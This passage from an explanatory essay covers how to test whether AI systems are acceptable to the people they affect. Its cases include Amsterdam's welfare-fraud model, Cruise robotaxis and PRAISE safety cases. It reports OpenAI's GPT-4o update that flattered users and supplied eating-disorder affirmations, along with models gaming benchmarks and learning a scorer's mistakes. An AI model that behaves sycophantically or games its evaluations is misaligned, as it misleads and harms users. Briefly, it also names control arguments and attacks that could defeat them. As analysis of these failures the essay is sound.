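| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

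The agreement rates of 78% to 88% are weak evidence that GPT-4o judged the images well, because few images deserved to pass. For four of the six objects, a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the researcher more often than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o was good at checking whether a cane was white but poor at checking whether braille dots formed valid characters, which would matter a great deal to a blind reader. It agreed with the researcher on the braille criterion only 39% of the time.

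The participants' contribution was still valuable. When Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write its own rubric for a braille notetaker, the rubric required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Participants also expressed preferences that factual knowledge alone could not supply. Notetakers come with either braille or ordinary keyboards, but participants wanted images to show a braille keyboard because it draws attention to reading by touch.

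The rubric leaves out some of the participants' views. They disagreed about whether a cane with red reflective tape was a good example, so the researchers did not include tape. Participants also gave conflicting verdicts on 33% of the workshop images, yet the final rubric returns one verdict for each image, so it still has the problem of the single label. The rubric matched the majority's view on more than 80% of images, but the researchers had used those same images to write it. A proper check would use new images and new judgements. The researchers also set no threshold for how many of a model's images should pass.

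*Measuring Preferred Representation* avoids checklists.

For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers worked with three disability organisations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, and two for people with dwarfism, in Kenya and the United States. Each organisation chose 400 photographs that showed its members as they wished to appear. A designated leader from each organisation then rated up to 300 AI-generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a separate model, or "Community Scorer", on each leader's ratings.

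The leaders gave one overall rating per image because separate criteria had not worked. They could not say whether it was worse to make a disabled adult look like a child or to leave out the disability. An overall rating also let the Kenyan leader for vision impairment reward a respectful classroom scene even if the braille device looked slightly wrong. The same image would have failed under an all-or-nothing rubric.

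The researchers tested the scorers on new images rated by the same leaders. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the scorers' agreement with the leaders was 0.22 for the Kenyan vision group, 0.35 for the Kenyan dwarfism group and 0.50 for the American one. Without ties, 0.22 would mean the scorer ordered about 61% of image pairs as the leader did, compared with 50% for guessing. The scorers were more useful as filters. An untrained model let through 95% to 100% of the images leaders rated badly, while the scorers let through 20% to 50% of them and kept 69% to 90% of those rated well.

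Relying on a single leader hides disagreement within the community. The Kenyan vision leader had consulted more than 50 people, which gives the ratings some authority, but her organisation represents more than 3,000 learners.

That leader's own ratings also shifted. When the leader rated images again six months later, the new ratings agreed only moderately with the first, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers had also removed the most offensive images, such as those of blind people wearing blindfolds, to spare the leaders from seeing them, so nobody knows whether the scorers would catch the worst cases.

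Experts can measure far more than these projects did. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) used expert definitions and existing benchmarks to build 809 measures of how chatbots affect people. They applied these measures to ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The automated judge matched the experts' majority view in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. That agreement supports the scoring, but it cannot show that the people using the chatbots would choose the same measures. The researchers note that one group may contest another's criteria.

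### Keeping a test in force

A test protects people only if someone runs it again after each update and acts on the result. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" that links each person's contribution to the change it led to and to a test that anyone with access can replay.

In Mushkani's illustration, residents at a planning workshop notice that AI-generated pictures of a waterfront leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator records the complaint, along with the terms of consent and payment. Engineers change the system and add a test with fixed prompts and a rubric the residents define. The first version passes, but a later update fails. A community representative then issues a "voucher" that pauses image generation until the engineers fix the fault, and the residents who contributed the test receive credit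 for catching it.

No public body has tried this yet. Mushkani checked that software could store the records, and examined documents from four urban projects in the Montreal area. None fully documented how particular contributions had led to changes, and only one specified how it paid participants. These gaps are a reason to keep better records, but they do not show that a ledger would give residents more influence. A voucher can stop a system only if the organisation running the system has agreed to be bound by it. Engineers could also leave inconvenient complaints out of the ledger, and detailed records could expose people who complained.

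The tests could still miss some of what the residents meant. A rubric that requires a continuous path might pass a picture of a path too steep for a wheelchair. The ledger would at least keep the original complaint next to the test, so a later reviewer could notice the difference.

### Whether the result is just another metric to game

Developers who know how a test works can improve their score without improving anything else. Branford and Kraft cite Meta's Llama 4. Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, said its results "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. They also describe FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI secretly helped to fund and agreed only verbally not to train on.

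Tests based on people's judgements are just as vulnerable. All seven criteria for the guide cane concern the cane itself, so a model could pass with a picture of a perfect cane held by someone wearing a blindfold. The Community Scorers carry a further risk, because their makers suggest using them to train image models as well as to filter images. A model trained to get high scores from a Community Scorer will learn the scorer's mistakes along with the community's preferences, and the same scorer cannot then detect those mistakes.

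The objection is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of acceptability, but a weaker reason to do without the test. If the hospital had no test for messages to patients, it could stop sending them without anyone in charge noticing. A failure would be informative even if staff had learned how to pass.

The hospital can also make the test harder to game by keeping some cases secret, replacing them regularly, and having someone other than the supplier run it. Mushkani suggests random reviews and limits on credits, so that people do not submit poor tests to earn credits. Most importantly, the hospital should keep asking new patients directly. If the share of messages that pass rises from 90% to 99% but the share of patients who say they knew what was happening stays at 60%, the hospital should rewrite the test with patients.

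## Cases where the metrics and the people affected disagreed

The hospital's messages to patients could pass their test while many patients did not know what was happening. Developers and public bodies have also seen people object to real systems that scored well on their metrics. The objectors were not always right, and some of their objections were mostly about things that a better metric could not have measured.

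### Amsterdam's "Smart Check"

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced, and payments can be late in the meantime. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) carries an investigation of the project by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and did not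 use gender, nationality or age. But it was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it could still learn the caseworkers' prejudices.

To test for bias, the city first had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four possible measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
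|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

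An applicant with nothing wrong in their application would probably care more about the third measure. The figures imply that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones needed no investigation. If the city had brought the second measure to 15% for both groups, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch one. The city could therefore have met its own definition of fairness while non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong still had good reason to object.

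The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its comments led them to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It also called the algorithm "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

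The 3% fraud rate is a weaker argument than it looks. Caseworkers already flagged about 7% of people, so even if they had caught every case of fraud, more than half of the people they flagged would have committed none. A more accurate model could have flagged fewer innocent people. The low fraud rate is a reason to investigate fewer people, whether caseworkers or a model selects them.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. They had reason to fear one, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud in a scandal that involved a risk-profiling algorithm.

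Two months after the council's letter, the first results showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they erred against women and Dutch nationals instead. Engineers then changed how much weight the model gave to past cases from each group. Most of the gap between nationalities disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of two large groups could still hide unfairness to a smaller one, such as migrant women.

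In 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found a bias against parents, which the city had not looked for.

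The model flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. Raising the score needed for a flag would have helped. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it may be chance. If equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would be statistically clear only if the model had wrongly flagged about 300 people, or a fifth of all applicants.

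The project team therefore had a reasonable case when it asked for another 12 months of testing. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with such a bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city returned applications to the caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that this was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and said the council had always said so. She and other advocates had wanted the city to work on the cost of living, the endless paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants, none of which another year of testing would have addressed.

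The city's own account no longer mentions the council's opposition. The *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* on openresearch.amsterdam present Smart Check as an example of participation to which the council gave "valuable input". They mention that the city discontinued the algorithm, but not that the council had asked for this.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains with unusual frankness how this happened.

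OpenAI refines its models by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and training them to produce more answers that score well. For this update it added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

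Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's knowledge, coding and conversation, and ran safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the ratings and behaviour of a small number of users given the new model with those of other users. The results were good. Some expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model at length, said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly raised sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the model.

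OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Users complained of flattery, and OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a worse example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

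OpenAI and its critics both opposed sycophancy, which the company's own rules for its models already discouraged, so the failure was one of measurement. The A/B test recorded whether people liked the model while they were using it. Someone told that a reckless business plan is brilliant may enjoy the answer and regret it a month later, and a spouse whose savings fund the plan never rates the model. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also part of both the training and the test, so a model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well on the test.

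User ratings were OpenAI's closest evidence of acceptance, and they wrongly favoured the update. The testers' unease turned out to be justified, but this doesn't show that unease is a reliable guide, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Their unease was still a good reason for a further check. With little effort, testers could have described the same quarrel to the model from each person's side and counted how often it agreed with whoever was speaking.

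OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to sometimes let volunteers try a model first, but the company still decides whether to launch.

### The Cruise collision

On 27 September 2023, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, reported that its driverless cars had 65% fewer collisions than San Francisco's ride-hail drivers, 94% fewer collisions in which they were the main contributor, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury (PR Newswire, *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*). Five days later, a Cruise car dragged a woman along the road.

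The data on human drivers in the comparison was solid. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* describes a university study of 5.6 million miles of driving, in which human drivers had 64.9 crashes per million miles. By Cruise's own analysis, 11.76 of these carried a meaningful risk of injury. Cruise also assumed that the human drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes.

The company had much less evidence about its own cars. It was refining figures it had published for its first million driverless miles, and the three percentages match 23, 2 and 3 crashes over that distance. Three risky crashes instead of 11.76 is a 74% reduction, but with so few crashes the 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 25% to 95%. The cars probably had fewer such crashes than ride-hail drivers, but a million miles was far too short to show what the cars would do in a rare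 emergency.

The comparison also covered only collisions, and the city's complaints were mostly about other problems. By August 2023, officials had received almost 600 reports of incidents involving Cruise and Waymo driverless cars, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, including cars that blocked fire engines or drove into emergency scenes. The city did not know how often the cars stopped unexpectedly, because the companies did not disclose it. It asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, to measure the companies' performance and to let the fleets grow in steps.

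On 10 August, the commission voted three to one to let both companies expand without limit. Mission Local (2023) reported that the dissenting commissioner wanted specific information about how the companies would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. Another commissioner, who had been Cruise's legal counsel until 2021, did not recuse himself. The city asked the commission to pause the expansion (San Francisco City Attorney, *San Francisco seeks reprieve from CPUC decision allowing unfettered autonomous vehicle expansion*, 2023).

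On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman on a crossing and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and a split second later the car pulled away to park at the roadside, dragging her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) shows that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked the moment she entered its lane. It had tracked both the woman and the other vehicle, but its software did not account for a possible collision between them.

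Koopman suggests that earlier complaints may have contributed to the dragging. Heavy criticism of robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic gives a company a strong incentive to make its cars clear the road quickly. If that is what happened, Cruise responded to one group's objection in a way that increased the danger to another. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) explains that, as a simple precaution, the car could have waited for a remote operator's confirmation before it moved again.

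The fire department's early statements were also incomplete, because its crews had found a woman pinned under a robotaxi and had no first-hand knowledge that a human driver had hit her first. Cruise's managers considered the coverage unfair and concentrated on correcting it. They were right about the human driver, but they left out that the robotaxi had then dragged her. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned what happened next from another agency. By then, more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging. The chief executive kept the fleet on the road, calling the event "extremely rare" and citing the company's overall safety record.

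The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October on two main, separate grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then grounded its whole driverless fleet to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its staff. A year later, Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). A lower crash rate would not have addressed the second ground for the suspension, which was about whether anyone could believe the company's figures.

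### Opposition to Waymo

San Francisco opposed Waymo's expansion at the same time as Cruise's, with much the same evidence. The city's evidence about injuries was weaker than Waymo's. The 600 reports did not include mileage and combined the two companies' cars. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer injury crashes over 7.14 million miles than human drivers would have had. Anyone who inferred from the Cruise collision that Waymo's cars were also more dangerous than human drivers was probably wrong.

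The fire chief told the regulator that the cars were "not ready for prime time" because of their effect on her department's work. A car can delay a fire engine without touching anything, so an injury rate neither supports nor refutes her complaint. Waymo replied that it had trained more than 900 of the city's police and firefighters. The city answered that the training did not address the current problems, and that the cars needed to get better at recognising caution tape and obeying people who direct traffic. Transport Topics reported that Waymo had a waiting list of more than 100,000 people, but this shows only that many people wanted a ride, and someone waiting for an ambulance might have judged the cars differently.

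The gap between beliefs and evidence is clearer in Los Angeles County, where residents surveyed by the University of Southern California in 2026 were generally sceptical about the safety of driverless taxis, despite Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes. If respondents meant that the cars were more likely than human drivers to injure someone, the record is strong evidence against them. But they may have been thinking of other risks, such as being stranded in a car that will not move, or they may not have believed a company's account of its own safety. A pollster could start by asking respondents how many crashes they expect.

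Some opponents would have objected even if the cars never crashed. Taxi and ride-hail drivers told the California commission that robotaxis would put them out of work, according to Automotive Dive. Waymo's safety record does not address that concern. Whether the city should protect the drivers' jobs, compensate them or do neither is a political question, and safety engineers have no special authority to settle it.

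### Telling the disagreements apart

An objection may come from a failure of measurement, a dispute over values or distrust of an institution, and each needs a different response.

It is easiest to check whether anyone has measured what people are complaining about. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, Cruise's crash comparison left out blocked fire engines, and Amsterdam never looked at parents. If the developer measures the missing quantity and both sides then agree about what to do, the dispute was about measurement, which is roughly how the GPT-4o case ended.

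To test whether a dispute is over values, evaluators can ask objectors whether they would accept the system if the fault were fixed. The Participation Council would probably have said no. It objected on the grounds of fundamental rights before there were any results. The timing alone proves little, because people who distrust an institution also object early, and van der Vliet said that the council had distrusted the project from the start. The council's reasons are better evidence. Its members also criticised the human process and wanted the city to work on different problems.

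Distrust shows up when people's answers depend on who supplies the figures. A researcher could have an independent body check a company's crash record, then give everyone that same record, telling half of them that it came from the company and the other half that the independent body had checked it. If the second group is much more willing to accept the cars, the company's credibility is part of the problem. The experiment cannot establish whether the distrust is justified, so evaluators also have to look at what the institution has disclosed and concealed in the past. In Cruise's case, the false report shows that distrust is justified.

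A single objection can involve all of these, as Amsterdam's did. The city's engineers responded mainly by reweighting the data, which could address only the part about measured bias. The council's question of whether the city should profile welfare applicants at all never came to a vote. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to begin, and felt that officials were informing the elected council instead of asking it to decide.

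These cases probably make objectors look more reliable than they are. Journalists and regulators investigate failures, but people rarely write about an update that seemed slightly wrong to a few testers and then worked well. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often affected people are right when they disagree with the metrics. The cases do support checking again when someone objects before launch, when the check may take a few days and nobody has been hurt yet.

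## Building a safety case for acceptability

OpenAI, Cruise and Amsterdam all had encouraging test results at some point and treated them as a reason to go ahead. A safety case would have required them to write down why they thought the results justified going ahead. Objectors could then have disputed that step. The developer has to state a warrant wherever the argument moves from one kind of claim to another: from a test to ordinary use, from use to harm, and from harm to acceptability.

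### A weak case and its missing premises

Suppose the pharmacy argues that its chatbot is acceptable because the attack success rate is only 2%. For the conclusion to follow, the pharmacy would need at least these further premises:

1. The judge marked the answers correctly, so about 2% of the test attempts really succeeded.
2. Real attackers will use similar methods and make no more attempts than the testers did.
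3. The attacks that succeed, about 4,800 a year in the free app, will do little harm.
4. The chatbot has no other serious hazards, such as giving an honest customer the wrong dose.
5. The remaining risk meets a defensible acceptance criterion.
6. The people who bear this risk get a fair share of the benefits or some compensation.
7. None of them could reasonably object to the launch.
8. Updates and new kinds of customer will not make any of this false.

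More testing could support the first four premises. The next three also need ethical reasons, and no attack success rate can supply those.

Published safety cases leave out warrants too. Feakins and colleagues criticise a frontier model's safety case that cites evidence for the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument for why that evidence rules out the risk.

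Many engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format developed at the University of York in the 1990s. It has separate symbols for claims, evidence, context and strategies, which explain how smaller claims support a larger one. The warrant belongs in the strategy. If a link needs a longer defence, Habli and colleagues mark it with a black square that refers the reader to a separate argument. For example, a claim that the developer has controlled every hazard needs a separate argument that the developer found them all.

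### The PRAISE pattern

Porter and colleagues designed a template for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable, which they call PRAISE, for principles-based ethics assurance. It uses four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. A team would work through it roughly as follows:

1. **State the top claim.** For a stated purpose and setting, affected people could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. The claim is about use, because people can misuse a well-designed system, and good intentions cannot make up for an unethical design.
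2. **List the benefits to each group.** The team records what kind of benefit each group gets, how likely it is and how much it matters to them, and plans how to check that it continues. Porter and colleagues quote Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".
3. **List the remaining risks to each group.** These include distress, loss of privacy, discrimination and lost income as well as injury.
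4. **List the constraints on autonomy.** This table covers only people close to the system. The team asks whether the system pushes them into choices or deceives them, whether it responds to things they consider relevant, whether they can consent, and whether they can stop it. A lone passenger at night, for instance, might not want a robotaxi to pick up a drunken stag party.
5. **Remove bad combinations of roles.** No group may bear only risk. A group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must get compensation, and nobody directly exposed may have their autonomy unduly constrained. If the team cannot remove such a combination, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that deployment would be unacceptable.
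6. **Check existing inequalities.** A service can benefit everyone a little and still leave a disadvantaged group further behind.
7. **Deliberate.** Affected people, or representatives they trust, go through the three tables with specialists from several fields and propose changes until everyone can endorse the result.

Transparency supports every step. The team has to disclose how the system works and why people made the decisions they did, and this information must be sufficient, true, relevant and clear. For example, a table of benefits is of little use to a pedestrian who cannot find out where the figures came from.

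The result also depends on which groups the team lists. Porter and colleagues ask whether the list should include the people who mine the minerals, the workers who label the training images, and people who will be alive decades from now. They warn that leaving such groups out to keep the work manageable can become "wilful myopia".

### A robotaxi service with invented numbers

Porter and colleagues illustrate PRAISE with an imaginary robotaxi service that runs between a city's main station and places in an area five miles wide. They give no figures, and those below are imaginary.

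An operator wants to run 300 driverless cars, which would make a million trips a year that people now make in ordinary taxis. Wheelchair users make another 20,000 taxi trips a year. The new cars have no ramps. The operator also expects 40 of the city's 60 wheelchair-accessible taxis to go out of business as they lose their other customers. Combined, the three tables might look like this:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk or loss | Autonomy |
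|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Fares fall from £12 to £9, waits from 10 minutes to 6, and injuries from 10 a year to 4 | 4 injuries a year; cameras in the cabin | Can refuse the ride or press a button to stop |
| Pedestrians | Injuries fall from 5 a year to 2 | 2 injuries a year; cameras on the street | Cannot opt out, so the council decides for them |
| Taxi drivers | £15,000 for each driver who loses work | 200 drivers lose their work | No say in the plan |
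| Wheelchair users | None shown | Waits rise from 20 minutes to 60 | Cannot board, and have less choice of when to travel |

The average wait over all these trips would fall from 10.2 minutes to 7.1, hiding the longer waits for wheelchair users.

Passengers and pedestrians both gain. The taxi drivers get something for their loss, so they pass the first test of role combinations, although the deliberation still has to settle whether £15,000 is enough. The wheelchair users fail that test because they bear only a loss.

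If the operator replied that wheelchair users are pedestrians too and share in the fall in injuries, it would have to show this. Suppose the cars' camera software missed 1 in 1,000 people on foot in tests but 1 in 100 wheelchair users. The fall in injuries among all pedestrians would then be weak evidence that wheelchair users were safer. Even if wheelchair users gained slightly, they would be due compensation. They already wait twice as long as everyone else, so the service would also deepen an existing inequality.

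The operator could pay wheelchair users for their longer waits, but the money would not make up for a missed hospital appointment. Fitting ramps to 100 of the cars would be better. With the 20 remaining accessible taxis, the city would have 120 vehicles that wheelchair users can board, twice as many as now. If that halves the wait, it would fall to 10 minutes. At £20,000 a ramp, the work would cost £2 million, or 40p a trip over five years. Passengers would still pay £2.60 less a trip than they do today.

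A wheelchair user at the deliberation might then point out that the driver usually fastens the chair to the floor. The operator would need attendants as well as ramps, and the council might limit the number of driverless cars until both were in place. The repaired case would include these steps:

| Claim | Evidence | Warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users gain | In a three-month pilot, their average wait was 10 minutes | They chose waiting time as the measure, and the pilot covered nights and bad weather |
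| The camera software detects wheelchair users as reliably as people on foot | 3,000 test crossings without a miss | By the 3/n rule, the miss rate is at most about 1 in 1,000, provided the tests used local streets and the kinds of chair people own |
| Drivers get fair compensation | £15,000 for each of 200 drivers | This is six months' earnings, the time similar drivers took to find comparable work |
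| No group could reasonably reject the service | The claims above, with a published record of objections and replies | Every group gains or gets fair compensation, and each alternative would burden someone more |

The warrants are the easiest part of this table to attack. For example, a 60-year-old driver could object that the "similar drivers" were mostly in their thirties.

Porter and colleagues suggest other conditions that the deliberation might produce, such as public monitoring of air quality and a review of the service if air quality falls below an agreed level. They want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the richest participants from dominating.

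### A trial on a hospital phone service

The first trial of PRAISE on a real system involved Dora, an automated assistant that phones patients for routine checks, for example after cataract surgery. Twelve NHS trusts were using Dora when Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) reported their interim findings in *Ethics in conversation*.

Dora's metrics were good. In a study of calls after cataract surgery, Dora had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86% compared with an eye specialist's recommendations. In another study, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave it a median score of 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it.

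Over four workshops, the team found that the developer had considered the risks to patients, hospitals and itself more thoroughly than the risks to front-line clinicians. Neither the accuracy figures nor the patients' ratings could have revealed this gap. If Dora handles the easy cases, clinicians may see only difficult ones and burn out faster. Trainees may lose the practice they get from routine calls. Hospitals decide whether to adopt Dora, so individual clinicians can do little to refuse it but may still be blamed for its mistakes.

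The effect on patients who speak no English was harder to judge. They cannot use Dora and may get worse care as a result. But they may also benefit from the time Dora frees for clinicians, since the average time to follow-up on one cataract pathway went from six weeks to a target of three to four.

The team found no clear case of a bad role combination, assuming that the limits on clinicians' autonomy were not "undue". The finding depends heavily on that assumption, which the team left open. The workshop participants were the paper's authors, half of whom worked for Dora's developer, and they were still planning sessions with a wider range of people. The trial is therefore good evidence that PRAISE can draw attention to a neglected group, but weak evidence that the people affected would accept the result.

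### How the BIG argument connects ethics to metrics

PRAISE does not explain how to establish that a car's software misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 wheelchair users. Habli and colleagues' BIG argument (for balanced, integrated and grounded) places PRAISE above two layers of engineering argument. The lower layers have to supply evidence for the safety claims in the ethical layer, and the ethical layer determines what the engineers need to show. For the robotaxi service, the layers might connect like this:

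| Layer | Requirement | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Wheelchair users are no worse off on the street | Tables by group, surveys, record of the deliberation |
| System | The whole car stops for wheelchair users as reliably as for people on foot | Reliability record, simulations, tests of backup sensors |
| Model | The camera software misses at most 1 in 1,000 wheelchair users, including in haze | Accuracy and robustness tests, checks of the training data |

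A reliability record mostly belongs in the system layer because crashes depend on the brakes, the backup sensors and the remote staff as well as the software. Adversarial robustness belongs in the model layer, but the system layer has to cover what happens when an attack succeeds.

The layers can also compensate for each other. If engineers cannot reduce the camera software's miss rate below 1 in 100, they might add a second sensor that catches 99 of every 100 wheelchair users the camera misses. Together, they would miss 1 in 10,000. The warrant is that the second sensor does not tend to fail on the same people. Both might miss a low wheelchair partly hidden behind a parked van, so the engineers would have to test for that.

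Habli and colleagues give a medical example of a requirement passing down the layers. A model had learned from records to recommend treatment for sepsis, including doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. Sudden changes in the dose can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The model recommended large changes in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3% of the same cases. After engineers retrained the model with a penalty for such changes, it recommended them in 8% of cases.

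The engineers got a measure from the hazard that an ordinary accuracy score would not have given them. But 8% is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and the difference is not acceptable just because the two figures are close. The ethical layer would have to weigh the extra risk against whatever the model does better, from the point of view of a patient who cannot be asked.

Robustness tests also need to reflect the setting. In another of Habli and colleagues' examples, researchers gradually added haze to the images they gave several classifiers. The classifiers' ranking changed as the haze thickened, so the best model on clear images could be the wrong one to buy for a foggy city.

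The BIG argument is still an outline. Its examples come from different systems, including a satellite that detects wildfires and a robot that helps people dress, and none follows one system through every layer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge a shortage of practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements and call for case studies.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models have usually argued for a narrower claim. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, defined a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer lists outcomes that would be unacceptable, breaks the system into parts, and argues that neither the parts nor their interactions are likely to produce these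 outcomes. There are four kinds of argument, which Clymer and colleagues compare to reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The robber is an infant.
- **Control:** monitoring and other restrictions prevent one. The robber is in jail.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause one but reliably behaves well. The robber does not steal.
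- **Deference:** a credible AI adviser judges the model to be safe. The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond.

Adversarial robustness matters most for control and trustworthiness, because an attacker who can talk a model out of its rules may defeat both.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) set out a similar approach in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Their example of an objective was a probability below 1 in 10 million a year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer and colleagues' example was a 0.1% chance of catastrophe while the system is in use, which is 10,000 times as high if that period is a year. Both figures were only illustrations, but neither paper derived its figure from what the people at risk would accept. Buhl and colleagues expected regulators to set the objectives in most regulated settings, and developers to do so in some cases. They did mention public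 input as one way to choose which capabilities count as too dangerous.

Current practice largely keeps this scope. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. When it published the framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework was still the basis for managing the most serious risks.

Buhl and colleagues say they focused on catastrophes because companies' own safety frameworks did, and add that safety cases could cover other risks. Following those frameworks does not justify the focus. Habli and colleagues give a better reason for it. Some capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, are dangerous wherever people use the model, so developers can test for them before anyone knows what people will use the model for. A developer also cannot consult the patients of a hospital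 that has not yet bought its model.

That is a good reason to start with catastrophes, but someone still has to accept the remaining risk. We don't need a survey to know that people object to a pandemic. It is less obvious how large a chance of one they would accept, and for what benefits, and the public may answer differently from a company that earns money from the model.

A safety case can also leave out harms short of catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage. Their own example shows how easily a developer can accept a risk on other people's behalf. The developer trains a model on human ratings to make it less likely to help with weapons, but this training can also make it more sycophantic. The "risk owner", whoever is responsible for the risk, may accept the extra sycophancy, even though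 users and their families would bear most of the harm. Feakins and colleagues also say that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much remaining risk to tolerate. Their redrawn safety case adds evidence from development and after release, but its top claim is still about catastrophe.

The pharmacy could therefore cite the model developer's safety case as evidence about weapons. It would need its own case for wrong doses.

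### Whether the principles are too vague

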